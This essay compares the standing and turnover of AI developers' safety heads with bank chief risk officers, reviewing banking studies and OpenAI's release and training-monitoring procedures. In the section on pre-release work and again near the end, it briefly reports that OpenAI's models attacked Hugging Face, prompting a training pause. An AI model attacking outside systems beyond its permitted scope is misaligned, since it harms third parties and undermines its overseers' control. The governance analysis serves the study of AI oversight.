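# Independence and turnover of safety leadership as a warning sign in AI developers

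## What a head of safety does, and why banks are the comparison

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ staff to find out what harm those models could do and to put protections in place before the public can use them. The safety head is the most senior person at such a company whose main job is this work, whatever their title. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used "head of safety", "head of safety systems" and "head of preparedness". Outsiders see little of the work because the companies run most of the tests and choose how much of the results to publish, but they can often see who holds the job and when that person leaves. What should outsiders conclude about the risks a company is taking if its safety head has little say or quits?

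A single case rarely settles whether a change in safety leadership is a warning sign. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) gives two readings of the change. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics thought a safety team inside research would be less able to delay or block a product. A month later, the facts were also in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, along with OpenAI's denial.

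Banks have had a comparable post for longer. A bank's chief risk officer (CRO) oversees all of its risks and can challenge the business units that take them. Researchers can check whether banks whose CROs have more standing tend to be safer, because there are thousands of banks, many name their executives publicly, and some fail. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, and none has a record long enough for the same check.

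### From danger test to release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's procedure in enough detail to follow a model through it. It is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules for testing models for severe dangers and for what it will do if it finds them. "Severe" here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice with basic technical training create a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help.

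The work starts with automated tests on every model the rules cover. Staff test a version that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it, and they treat the score as a lower bound. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study such as a laboratory trial by outsiders. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides. For major releases, OpenAI publishes a summary of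 the tests and its reasons.

The safety head runs teams that supply much of this material and, with the panel, oversees how the company carries out the procedure. According to The Next Web, Heidecke's job included the danger tests and model alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend.

An objection can fail at several points. The panel's chair settles disagreements among its members. The chief executive can reject the panel's advice and accept the remaining risk, or decide without consulting the panel, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The chief executive also appoints the chair and the members to one-year terms, so a member who often objects has some reason to worry about not being reappointed. A High model is not supposed to be released until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the chief executive makes management's final decision about what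 is sufficient. Only the board of directors can reverse that decision.

Since the summer of 2026, more of the job has come before any release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of the company's training. Its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra looked as if it might be Critical for cybersecurity. Under the new rules, an automated monitor that detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's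 first. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. A safety head who objects at this stage is holding up research, possibly before there is a product.

Other developers assign final authority differently. Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, according to Google (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) promised that models with severe risks would reach general release only if a corporate governance body approved the safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could report breaches anonymously to a "Responsible Scaling Officer".

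### The same job in a bank

Eric Holmquist, a consultant and former chief risk officer (CRO), told the trade publication Banking Dive that a CRO's two main duties are to build the bank's system for managing risk and to challenge the executives who take the risks. If a lending unit wants to offer loans through a financial technology company, for example, the CRO's staff estimate what the bank could lose if borrowers default, interest rates move or the partner's systems fail. The CRO compares that estimate with the amount of risk the bank has said it will bear, and asks whether the price of the loans covers the risk. The bank can then accept the risk, reduce it, charge more for it or pass it to someone else. At large banks, the CRO also weighs in on strategy and on whether executives' performance reviews take risk into account.

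The business usually makes the final decision. Bankers once thought of the CRO as someone with a veto, but the current view, in Holmquist's words, is that the CRO "should lead by influence, not by authority". Gale Simons-Poole, the CRO of the lender BHG Financial, said, "Are you always going to win? No." Much like a CRO, a head of safety assesses risks and raises objections, but someone else decides.

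The two jobs differ more in who sets their rules. Banking Dive reports that US banks with $50 billion or more in assets must have a CRO, and bank examiners look at how well a bank manages its risks. A safety head works mostly under rules that the company wrote for itself, though that is changing somewhat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, was written to meet the requirements of a California law and an EU code of practice.

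### The three lines model

Risk managers have a standard way to divide this work, called the three lines model, which Schuett (2022) adapted to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. The first line is the people who make the product and so take the risk, and they manage that risk day to day. The second line advises, monitors and challenges them. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which is outside management, checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs, and reports to the board.

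In a bank, the risk-takers might be the staff who invest customers' deposits in long-term bonds. Those bonds lose value when interest rates rise, which contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023. The CRO's staff are the overseers. They work out how much the bank would lose if rates rose, set a limit on that loss, and object when the investment staff get near it. The auditors assess this oversight, not the bonds themselves. They check that the CRO's staff calculate the possible loss properly and that someone acts when the bank passes the limit, and they tell the board if either isn't happening.

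Schuett places the researchers who lead individual projects at an AI company among the risk-takers. A team that tests their model for dangerous abilities and contests its release acts as an overseer. An internal auditor would check whether that team ran its tests at full strength, whether its report matches the raw results, and whether anyone followed up on the warnings.

Real safety heads only partly fit this description. Someone responsible both for making models behave and for testing whether they are dangerous is partly evaluating their own work. If that person also reports to the head of research, they work for someone whose risk-taking they are supposed to oversee. Chen's argument for integration still has force, because people who join a project early can change its design instead of only approving or rejecting it at the end.

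The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland that Schuett cites, 88% said their organisation used it, as did 96% of those at financial institutions. In 2022 he found no sign that the large technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it, although the technology companies seemed to have internal auditors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued that AI developers should have internal auditors too. Schuett wrote that auditors could find safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and take reports from whistleblowers. He conceded that they add friction and that senior managers can capture them.

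The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none. The existing evidence covers only internal audit. In one survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of units that auditors had visited perceived a larger drop in risk than managers of other units, but their perceptions don't establish that disasters became less likely. Critics add that risk-takers have reasons to put profit first, and that overseers are too close to them, may lack the expertise to challenge them, and may see only what the risk-takers choose to show. The model is a good way to describe who does what, but adopting it does not show that a company is safe.

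### What a board can do that a chief executive cannot

A board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Many boards delegate detailed oversight of risk to a committee of directors, called a risk committee, to which a CRO may report. Schuett recommends that an AI company's CRO report to both the chief executive and this committee. OpenAI announced such a committee, the Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2025), it oversees major model releases. The committee can demand reports and review decisions. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, and addressed their protest to this committee and two advisory bodies.

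A board can reverse a bad decision, and it can also protect the person who objects to one. A chief executive can promise never to punish an objection, but can also withdraw that promise when it matters. A board can prevent this by taking the decision away from the chief executive. James Lam, who chaired the risk committee of E\*Trade Bank, told Banking Dive that he sought a written rule barring the chief executive from hiring or firing the CRO, or changing the CRO's pay, without the committee's approval. Removal protection is a rule that an officer can be dismissed only with the consent of a body other than the chief executive, or only for stated reasons.

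Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also gives a role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the trust must both approve when the company's case for going ahead rests partly on how little risk its model adds to what competitors already pose. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

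However, the board's power to reverse a decision is of little use if the safety head's warnings reach it only through the chief executive, because the directors may not learn about the decision.

### Post, power, independence and stability

People who speak of "strong safety leadership" may mean any of four things, and a company can have one without the others.

A company can have a post for a head of safety or risk without anyone filling it. Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer post was empty for much of 2022. A post is vacant when it has no permanent holder, even if someone is acting in it. By that definition, OpenAI had a vacancy in July 2026, when it named Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems.

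A safety head's power is what they can do, such as see test results, direct staff and computing, or delay a launch. Independence is the ability to assess and object to a risk without depending for pay, resources or employment on those who profit from taking it. It depends largely on the reporting line, meaning the person or body that directs, evaluates and can dismiss the officer. A safety head who can block any release, but whom the chief executive can fire at any time, has power but very little independence. An outside reviewer is independent but has very little power if the company can ignore the findings.

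Stability concerns the person in the post and is usually measured by tenure, or how long that person has held it. It is the easiest of the four for an outsider to observe but probably the hardest to interpret. An officer may last ten years because the board protects her or because she has never objected to anything.

### The argument in four steps

People who treat trouble in the safety head's office as an alarm are relying, often without saying so, on an argument like this:

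1. Strong, independent risk officers make banks safer.
2. Short tenures, vacancies and dismissals precede bank trouble.
3. AI developers resemble banks in the ways that matter.
4. So weak or unstable safety leadership at an AI developer is a warning sign.

The first premise is a causal claim that the same bank would have taken fewer bad risks with a stronger CRO. The second requires only that departures regularly come before losses. A CRO might leave because she sees the losses coming, or the chief executive might remove her for objecting, or the losses might grow because nobody was in the post to object. In each case, outsiders could learn something from the departure, whether or not it caused the losses.

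The third premise depends on what "the ways that matter" are. The most likely candidates are that the people who take the risks collect the gains while others bear much of the loss, that outsiders cannot easily inspect those risks, and that both industries face tail risk, meaning rare but very large losses. Because such losses are rare, several good years are weak evidence that a company has been careful rather than lucky.

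The argument that weak leadership is a warning sign depends on the first premise, and the argument that unstable leadership is one depends on the second. Both also depend on the third. Even if powerful CROs turned out to do nothing for a bank's safety, a sudden resignation could still be a sign of trouble without being its cause.

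## Whether powerful risk officers make banks safer

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 hurt some banks far more than others. After talking to the largest financial institutions, supervisors from five countries concluded in 2008 that those that had fared well had strong, independent risk management, which the supervisors saw as one reason for the difference. But they already knew which firms had lost the most, and this could have influenced their view of how well each was managed. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested the idea more rigorously by measuring the standing of risk officers from documents that banks had filed before the losses. Later studies used different measures and got different results. Banks mostly did better in these studies if their chief risk officer (CRO) had high rank and pay or reported to the board. Simply having a CRO was not associated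 with doing better, and by one measure banks with a CRO took more risk.

### An index of the officer's standing

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 74 listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Together these held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1999 to 2007, the two economists read the companies' annual reports and shareholder filings and recorded five things:

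- whether the CRO was an executive officer (true in 52% of the yearly observations)
- whether the CRO was one of the five highest-paid executives (20%)
- the CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's (32% on average)
- whether any outside director on the risk committee had worked in banking (23%)
- whether the committee met more often than the average committee (46%)

They combined the five measures into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures what the measures have in common. This meant they didn't have to decide how much a pay rise should count relative to an extra meeting. However, the method weights each measure by how closely it moves with the others, which may have little to do with how many losses it prevents.

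The pay figures are also imprecise. Companies had to publish pay only for their top five executives. When the CRO was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli estimated the CRO's pay as just below that of the fifth. When a company reported no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay if they could find it. For about four-fifths of the observations, the figure is either an estimate or another executive's pay. They argue that such errors make a link with risk harder to find, and their results became stronger when they gave companies with no reported CRO a pay score of zero.

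Tail risk here is the average fall in a company's stock on the worst 5% of days for the S&P 500, which tracks large US companies. That is about a dozen days a year, and the average company's stock fell 2.5% on those days. Companies with a higher risk management index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. An increase of one standard deviation in that index, roughly the typical gap between a company and the average, was associated with tail risk 0.62 standard deviations lower. If tail risk followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a company from the middle to safer than about 73% of companies. The stock's ordinary volatility fell by a similar amount.

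Companies with a high index in 2006 also held fewer mortgage securities without government backing, and a smaller share of their loans went bad in 2007 and 2008.

According to Ellul and Yerramilli, another study from the same period (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2009) measured a risk manager's standing by their share of the total pay of a lender's top five executives. Borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages from lenders where that share was higher. Defaults are a more direct measure than stock prices of whether a lender made bad loans. It is a little unclear whose pay this was, because Ellul and Yerramilli call the officer a risk manager in their main text and a chief financial officer in a footnote.

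### Whether cautious banks simply promote their risk officers

None of this shows that the CRO caused the caution. A bank with a cautious culture may take few risks and also give its CRO a high rank, which would make high-ranking CROs look effective even if they had no effect on risk. The opposite bias is also possible, because a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong CRO to manage them, and strong CROs would then look dangerous.

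Ellul and Yerramilli's main defence was to compare each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the company, such as a cautious culture. They also removed the effect of whatever affected all companies in a given year. The comparison cannot account for a culture that changes. A new chief executive who arrives after a bad year might sell risky assets and promote the chief risk officer in the same month, and the sale alone could explain the lower risk.

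To address that, they used the generalized method of moments, a statistical technique that predicts a company's current index from its history at least three years back and relies only on the predicted part. The link still held. The technique works only if that older history affects today's risk solely through the current index, which is hard to verify for any company whose habits last.

Ellul and Yerramilli substantially revised their working paper before the Journal of Finance published it in 2013. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012), the revised manuscript, covered 72 companies but a much longer period, 1995 to 2010. It also redefined tail risk as the average fall in a company's stock on that stock's worst 5% of days. This measure suits the question better because a bank can have its own disaster while the market is calm. A higher index was still associated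 with lower tail risk the next year.

They also tested for the effect of culture, using the Russian financial crisis of 1998, in which some banks lost heavily. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had a lower index from 1999 to 2009, and their index rose no faster than other banks'. If banks chose their controls to match their risks, the banks that suffered most should have strengthened their controls most. The result supports the view that some banks are habitually careless, both in the risks they take and in the officers they appoint. This weakens the main result less than it might seem to, because comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any habit that never changes.

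Ellul and Yerramilli also used an instrument, a variable that shifts the index but has no other connection to risk. They chose the average change in the index at similar banks, on the theory that banks copy each other's organisation. That condition would not hold if a warning from regulators or a scandal at a competitor led a whole group of banks to promote their CROs and cut their risks at the same time.

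The revised manuscript makes more cautious causal claims than the working paper. In it, Ellul and Yerramilli wrote that powerful risk managers and changing appetites for risk probably both matter, and that their effects are very difficult to separate. They claimed only that changing appetites could not explain the whole result. On this evidence, some causal effect is more likely than not, but it could be much smaller than the correlation suggests.

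They also found that companies with a higher index had better stock returns in 2007 and 2008, but not in other years. A board that judged its CRO by the share price would therefore have seen no benefit before the crisis.

### Seven banks and six banks

The index contains almost nothing about whom the CRO reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected that information for 2006 and compared it with stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Compared with other banks with similar finances and governance, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose CRO reported directly to the board and about 28 points lower at banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive. These gaps are very large, given that the average bank in this group lost 26%. Return on equity, a measure of profit,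 showed the same pattern.

Aebi and colleagues expected a chief executive to care most about growth and a CRO to care most about the risks of growth. This could explain the result, because a CRO who works for the chief executive is in a weak position when the two disagree.

However, Aebi and colleagues knew the reporting line at only 85 banks. The CRO reported to the board in seven of these and to the chief executive in six. With groups this small, one unlucky or badly run bank could account for much of a 28-point gap. The estimates also came from a model with 16 explanatory variables, which is a lot for 85 banks. The pattern held in all of the many variations they tried, including controls for losses in 1998, but every variation relied on the same 13 banks.

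The result is harder to interpret because the comparison group was the 72 other banks, many of which had no CRO among their top executives. A CRO who reports to the chief executive might be less useful than one who reports to the board, but that doesn't explain why such a CRO would be worse than none. Perhaps the appointment made other managers less careful, or perhaps these six banks were in riskier businesses in ways the model did not capture. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no instrument to test for this.

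Two of their other results are more reliable because they come from a larger sample of 372 banks. Neither having the CRO on the executive board, the bank's top management team, nor having a risk committee made a significant difference to returns in the crisis. In the smaller sample, where they could also count meetings, having a committee that rarely met was associated with worse returns, and each additional meeting with better ones. On their main estimates, a committee had to meet about six or seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank without one, but the average committee met about four times.

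### Chief risk officers and risky derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a stock, a currency or the chance that a borrower defaults. Banks can use derivatives to protect against losses or to bet. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) asked why US banks bought so many new and complicated derivatives before 2008, just as regulators were trying to restrain risk and banks were appointing CROs.

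They examined the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives: credit derivatives, and swaps and options that banks trade privately instead of on an exchange. They were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and simpler. If banks had appointed CROs merely because their trading was growing, we would expect their use of the simpler contracts to have grown too.

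Pernell and colleagues proposed two explanations, one of which is that CROs' aims had changed. Risk managers gained influence in the troubled 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few bankers wanted to hear about catastrophe. To show that they were still useful, they began to offer higher profit for a given amount of risk instead of less risk. The American Sociological Association, whose journal published the study, quotes Pernell as saying that CROs came to regard a bank's safety cushion as a margin that did nothing for shareholders. Derivatives allowed a bank to use up that cushion while staying within its limits. On this account, the CROs' job was to bring the bank up to its limit, and they did it well.

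The other explanation is that appointing a CRO makes other managers less careful. Psychologists call people's tendency to allow themselves a bad act after a good one moral licensing, as when someone orders dessert because they went to the gym. Dobbin and his co-authors suggested that something similar, which they called "organizational licensing", can happen to an organisation. Once a bank has appointed an executive to look after risk, the managers of its trading desks may feel that someone else is dealing with the problem and stop policing themselves. The bank would then take more risk even with an excellent CRO, if the CRO could not make up for all the care that the traders had stopped taking.

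The pattern may have other causes. A bank about to expand into credit derivatives had good reason to hire a CRO first, because those contracts are harder to understand than futures. This would also explain why the simpler contracts did not grow. Ellul and Yerramilli found in their revised manuscript that banks with larger derivatives operations tended to have a higher index, as one would expect if complex trading led banks to strengthen risk management. A large holding of derivatives is also not necessarily a large risk, since some contracts offset others.

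Pernell herself noted that many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. She wondered whether Canadian CROs saw their job differently, or whether chief executives and investors there kept them in line. Either explanation would mean that a CRO's effect depends heavily on what the bank wants from one.

### When the law requires a risk officer

The best way to find out whether CROs make banks safer would be to assign them to banks at random. The closest thing to that so far is the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in July 2010 in response to the crisis. The act and the rules that followed it required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. Some already met these requirements. The others had until 2015, and they presumably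 complied because they had to.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used this to build two tests. The first, called difference-in-differences, compared banks that had to make a change with banks that were already compliant:

*effect = (change in risk at banks that had to comply) − (change in risk at banks that already did)*

Each change is the difference between the years before the law and the years after the bank complied. Subtracting the second change from the first removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the economic recovery or the act's other rules, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

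The other test, called regression discontinuity, used the size thresholds. A bank with $10.5 billion in assets is similar to one with $9.5 billion, but the law required only the larger one to have a risk committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion. Balasubramanyan and colleagues looked for such a drop among banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion.

Neither test showed an effect from risk committees. Stock volatility fell at nearly all large banks after the law, but it fell no more at those that had just set up a committee. For chief risk officers, the difference-in-differences test showed an increase in risk equal to 23% of the typical bank's volatility.

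That increase probably isn't real. The banks that already had a CRO became much more volatile during the crisis than those that didn't, so their volatility fell more when it ended. If one group's volatility fell from 4 to 2 and the other's from 3 to 2, the formula would give an increase of 1 for the second group, even though its risk had gone down. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

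The CRO test also relied on only four banks, because 19 of the 23 banks above $50 billion at both relevant dates already had a CRO. With so few banks, a researcher could miss a substantial benefit. The threshold test was impossible for CROs because only three banks near $50 billion qualified. The result on risk committees is more reliable because it draws on 14 banks that had to start complying and 38 that already complied.

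The published version uses data up to 2018 and adds bad loans to the measures of risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the four researchers, reports results from 120 variations of the analysis. Having a committee or CRO was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in 83%. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction. These results don't support the idea that the requirement reduced risk, although the variations reuse the same banks, so they are far from 120 separate tests.

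Balasubramanyan and colleagues also removed banks that failed or were acquired by other banks, because they needed to compare the same banks before and after the law. As a result, the study cannot show whether the requirement prevented failures. If CROs and risk committees mainly prevent rare disasters, a study of survivors will tend to understate their value, because it leaves out banks that collapsed without them. It could also overstate their value if banks that complied later failed and were dropped from the sample.

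### Whether power explains the difference

One possible explanation for these results is that a CRO's power reduces risk and the title alone does nothing. Balasubramanyan and colleagues lean towards a version of this view. They describe their results as complementary to Ellul and Yerramilli's, and suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having a CRO or a committee. They also counted only officers with the word "risk" in their title as CROs, while Ellul and Yerramilli's published study included chief credit, lending and compliance officers with responsibility for the whole company. By that broader definition, every company in the published study had a CRO by 2008, so the differences between companies in that year must have come from rank, pay and the committee.

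Sorting the results by what each study measured shows how well this works.

| What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Whether the bank has a CRO | More risky derivatives (Pernell and colleagues); no reduction in risk when the law requires one (Balasubramanyan and colleagues) |
| Whether the CRO is in top management | No significant difference in crisis returns (Aebi and colleagues) |
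| The risk manager's share of top pay | Fewer mortgage defaults (Keys and co-authors) |
| Whether the CRO reports to the board | Higher crisis returns, from seven banks (Aebi and colleagues) |
| Whether the CRO reports to the chief executive | Lower crisis returns, from six banks (Aebi and colleagues) |
| Rank, pay and the risk committee together | Lower tail risk (Ellul and Yerramilli) |

The top and bottom rows fit the idea, but the rows between them fit less well. Rank is part of Ellul and Yerramilli's index, yet in Aebi and colleagues' study a CRO's seat in top management made no difference. All six CROs who reported to the chief executive had such a seat, and their banks did worst. So "power" cannot mean seniority alone. It might mean seniority and independence from the chief executive, but no study has tested that combination on more than a few banks.

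The Dodd-Frank results raise the same problem. The rules required a CRO with experience of assessing risk who reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee, which is close to what Aebi and colleagues recommend. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether banks had followed these requirements, and they say some banks may have appointed a CRO without giving them any power. Someone who believes that powerful CROs make banks safer can therefore argue that the mandated CROs were weak. But if the only evidence of their weakness is that risk did not fall, no result could count against the theory.

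The power theory leaves out what the officer uses the power for. According to Pernell and colleagues, banks moved risk experts into top management and gave them much more influence, which the experts used to promote derivatives. A powerful CRO who wants the most profit for a given risk would score the same on any index of rank and pay as one who wants to avoid ruin.

Another explanation could fit most of these results at least as well, which is that careful banks choose to have powerful CROs and would have been careful without them. If so, banks that chose powerful CROs would tend to be safer, but forcing a bank to appoint one would not make it safer. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, 2023), a summary of the Dodd-Frank study, suggests a milder possibility, that the banks that stood to benefit from a CRO or committee may already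 have had one by 2010.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, also suggests that choice matters. It compared banks that had set up a risk committee before Dodd-Frank with banks that did so because of it. Risk did not fall at the banks that the law forced to set one up. Banks that had chosen to have a committee had lower tail risk, although their stock was more volatile overall. Where the members of a voluntary committee knew more about risk, the bank had fewer bad loans. However, setting up a committee voluntarily is not always a sign of seriousness. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Hines and Peters (2015), who studied financial institutions that did so between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

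Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks and concluded that the committees do monitor management. The chairs spoke to their CROs directly and thought this relationship brought them bad news early. They also said that about half of their meeting time went on regulatory matters, which may be one reason that committees required by law achieve less than committees that banks wanted. The chairs were describing their own work, so they had some reason to describe it favorably.

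It is hard to tell whether powerful chief risk officers make banks careful or whether banks that are already careful give them power, and both are probably true to some degree. There is reasonably good evidence that the title alone does not help. The evidence that power helps is weaker and comes mostly from Ellul and Yerramilli's comparison of the same banks over time. For a company that is not already inclined to be careful, the discouraging Dodd-Frank results are more relevant.

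### Bad days are not failures

Nearly all of these studies measure how a bank's stock behaved, but the public cares about whether the bank collapses. Even "tail risk" here covers the worst dozen or so trading days of every year, including good years. In the working paper, the average fall on those days was 2.5%. A CRO who makes those days a little milder has not necessarily made a loss large enough to destroy the bank any less likely.

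A bank's stock can look safe even when its business is risky. For example, a bank that sells insurance against an unlikely event collects steady fees and has a calm stock price until the event happens. Investors can price only the dangers they know about. When they expect the government to rescue a large bank, its stock may also look safer than its business is.

Another problem with the stock returns that Aebi and colleagues used is that they measure losses to shareholders, who can lose a great deal while a bank's depositors lose nothing. Bad loans and mortgage defaults are closer to the real business of a bank, and the results on both favour strong risk management. But these too are mostly ordinary losses. Ellul and Yerramilli chose their companies from the largest that existed at the end of 2007, so their study also omits banks that had disappeared before then.

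Studies of actual bank failures look at how long executives stayed in their posts, not at how much power the chief risk officer had. Whether a powerful chief risk officer makes a bank less likely to fail remains largely untested.

### What carries over to AI developers

Ellul and Yerramilli argue for a strong CRO partly because depositors and lenders have little reason to watch what a bank does. The government insures deposits, and lenders to a very large bank expect a rescue. AI developers have the same problem in a more extreme form. Their investors can lose no more than they put in, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people with no connection to the company.

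This likeness is a reason to want someone inside the company who will object, but it also shows a limit of using the CRO as a model. A CRO holds a bank to the amount of risk its board has accepted, and the board answers to shareholders. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and by some estimates did worse. They suspected that boards had pushed for risks that shareholders wanted at the time. A safety head who reports to a board like that could do the job perfectly and still allow far more danger than the public would accept. Reporting to a board helps only if its members care about losses to outsiders, which is presumably why Anthropic gives a role to trustees with no financial stake.

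Profit also tends to come before harm in both industries. A trader can collect bonuses for years on a bet that eventually ruins the bank. An AI company gains customers on the day it releases a model, while misuse may come much later, if at all. In the meantime, the company can see what it spends on a safety head but not what it gains. Strong CROs likewise made no apparent difference to banks' share prices until 2007. The parallel is weaker for dangers that appear quickly. OpenAI paused part of its training in 2026 after its models attacked Hugging Face, and that feedback came much faster than a bank gets from a bad mortgage.

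Outsiders have trouble seeing the risks at both banks and AI developers. Ellul and Yerramilli note that investors find it difficult to tell a skilled bank from one that is earning extra money by taking tail risks that have not yet caused losses. Traders can also change a bank's position faster than a board that meets occasionally can follow. An AI developer that runs most of its own safety tests and trains new models continually is similarly hard to monitor. The argument for an informed insider carries over well, since there may be nobody else in a position to notice the risks.

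Licensing could also occur at AI companies, where researchers who think the safety team will catch any problem may look less hard for problems themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a reason to ask how appointing a prominent safety head affected everyone else's habits, as well as what the safety head does.

The differences are at least as important. A CRO can usually quantify a risk. Records of millions of mortgages, for example, show how often borrowers default and how much lenders lose. The CRO can then hold the bank to a numerical limit. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so a safety head has to argue from test results and judgement about what they mean. A chief executive will find it easier to overrule that judgement than to excuse a breach of a numerical limit.

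Banks' experience with new products is probably the best guide, because they were in a similar position. Before the crisis, some institutions assumed that complex new mortgage securities would be as stable as top-rated corporate debt, because rating agencies had given both the same grade. They had plenty of data, but it didn't measure the relevant risk. The evidence on whether CROs help with such products is mixed. Companies with a high Risk Management Index held fewer of the mortgage securities that went bad, but banks with a CRO held more of the new derivatives. If AI is more like a new derivative than an ordinary mortgage, the average result for banks overstates what a safety head can do.

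Banks also have outside examiners, while AI developers still write most of their own safety rules. It isn't clear whether this makes a safety head matter more or less than a CRO. Fewer outsiders restrain an AI developer, so a safety head has more to do, and a good one might make more difference. But when a CRO loses an argument with the chief executive, both know that an examiner may later ask about it. Some of the influence that researchers attribute to a CRO's rank and pay may really come from the regulator. A safety head has less of that backing, and I expect this to matter more, at least for objections that would cost the company a lot of money.

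Finally, researchers had dozens or hundreds of banks to compare, yet relied on only seven, six or four for some of the questions that matter most here. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and they differ in size, ownership and products as well as in how they treat their safety heads, so a study like Ellul and Yerramilli's is not possible. Researchers could instead look at individual decisions, including how often a safety head objected, what happened next, and whether the company released the model anyway. Near misses could also help, since they are much more common than disasters. But developers hold most of those records, and AI has no real equivalent of the bank filings that showed researchers the CRO's rank and pay.

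## Reporting lines and security from dismissal

Outsiders seldom learn how often a safety head objected to a release or what happened next. They have a better chance of learning the terms on which that person holds the job, since companies often put such terms in writing. Nobody can look up "independence" in a company's rules, but it breaks down into four questions that the rules may answer:

- Who appoints the officer, sets the officer's pay and can dismiss them?
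- Can the officer speak to the board without the chief executive present?
- Can the officer delay a release?
- Does the officer control enough staff and computing power to do the work?

Regulators have already answered most of these questions for bank risk officers and privacy officers. Their rules show that protecting these officers is practical, but not that it reduces risk. None of the bank studies tested protection from dismissal by itself.

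### Who hires and fires

The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) covers US bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets. The chief risk officer (CRO) must report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, and the CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. A bonus that grew with trading profits would be hard to reconcile with that rule. But the requirements don't mention dismissal, so a chief executive might still be able to fire a CRO for raising concerns.

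Under guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023), which supervises US national banks, a bank's risk staff count as independent only if the board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and annual pay of the person who leads them. No executive of a "front line unit" may oversee the risk staff. Front line units include any part of the bank that is accountable for a risk and works to bring in revenue or cut costs. The group that trains an AI company's next commercial model would fit that description.

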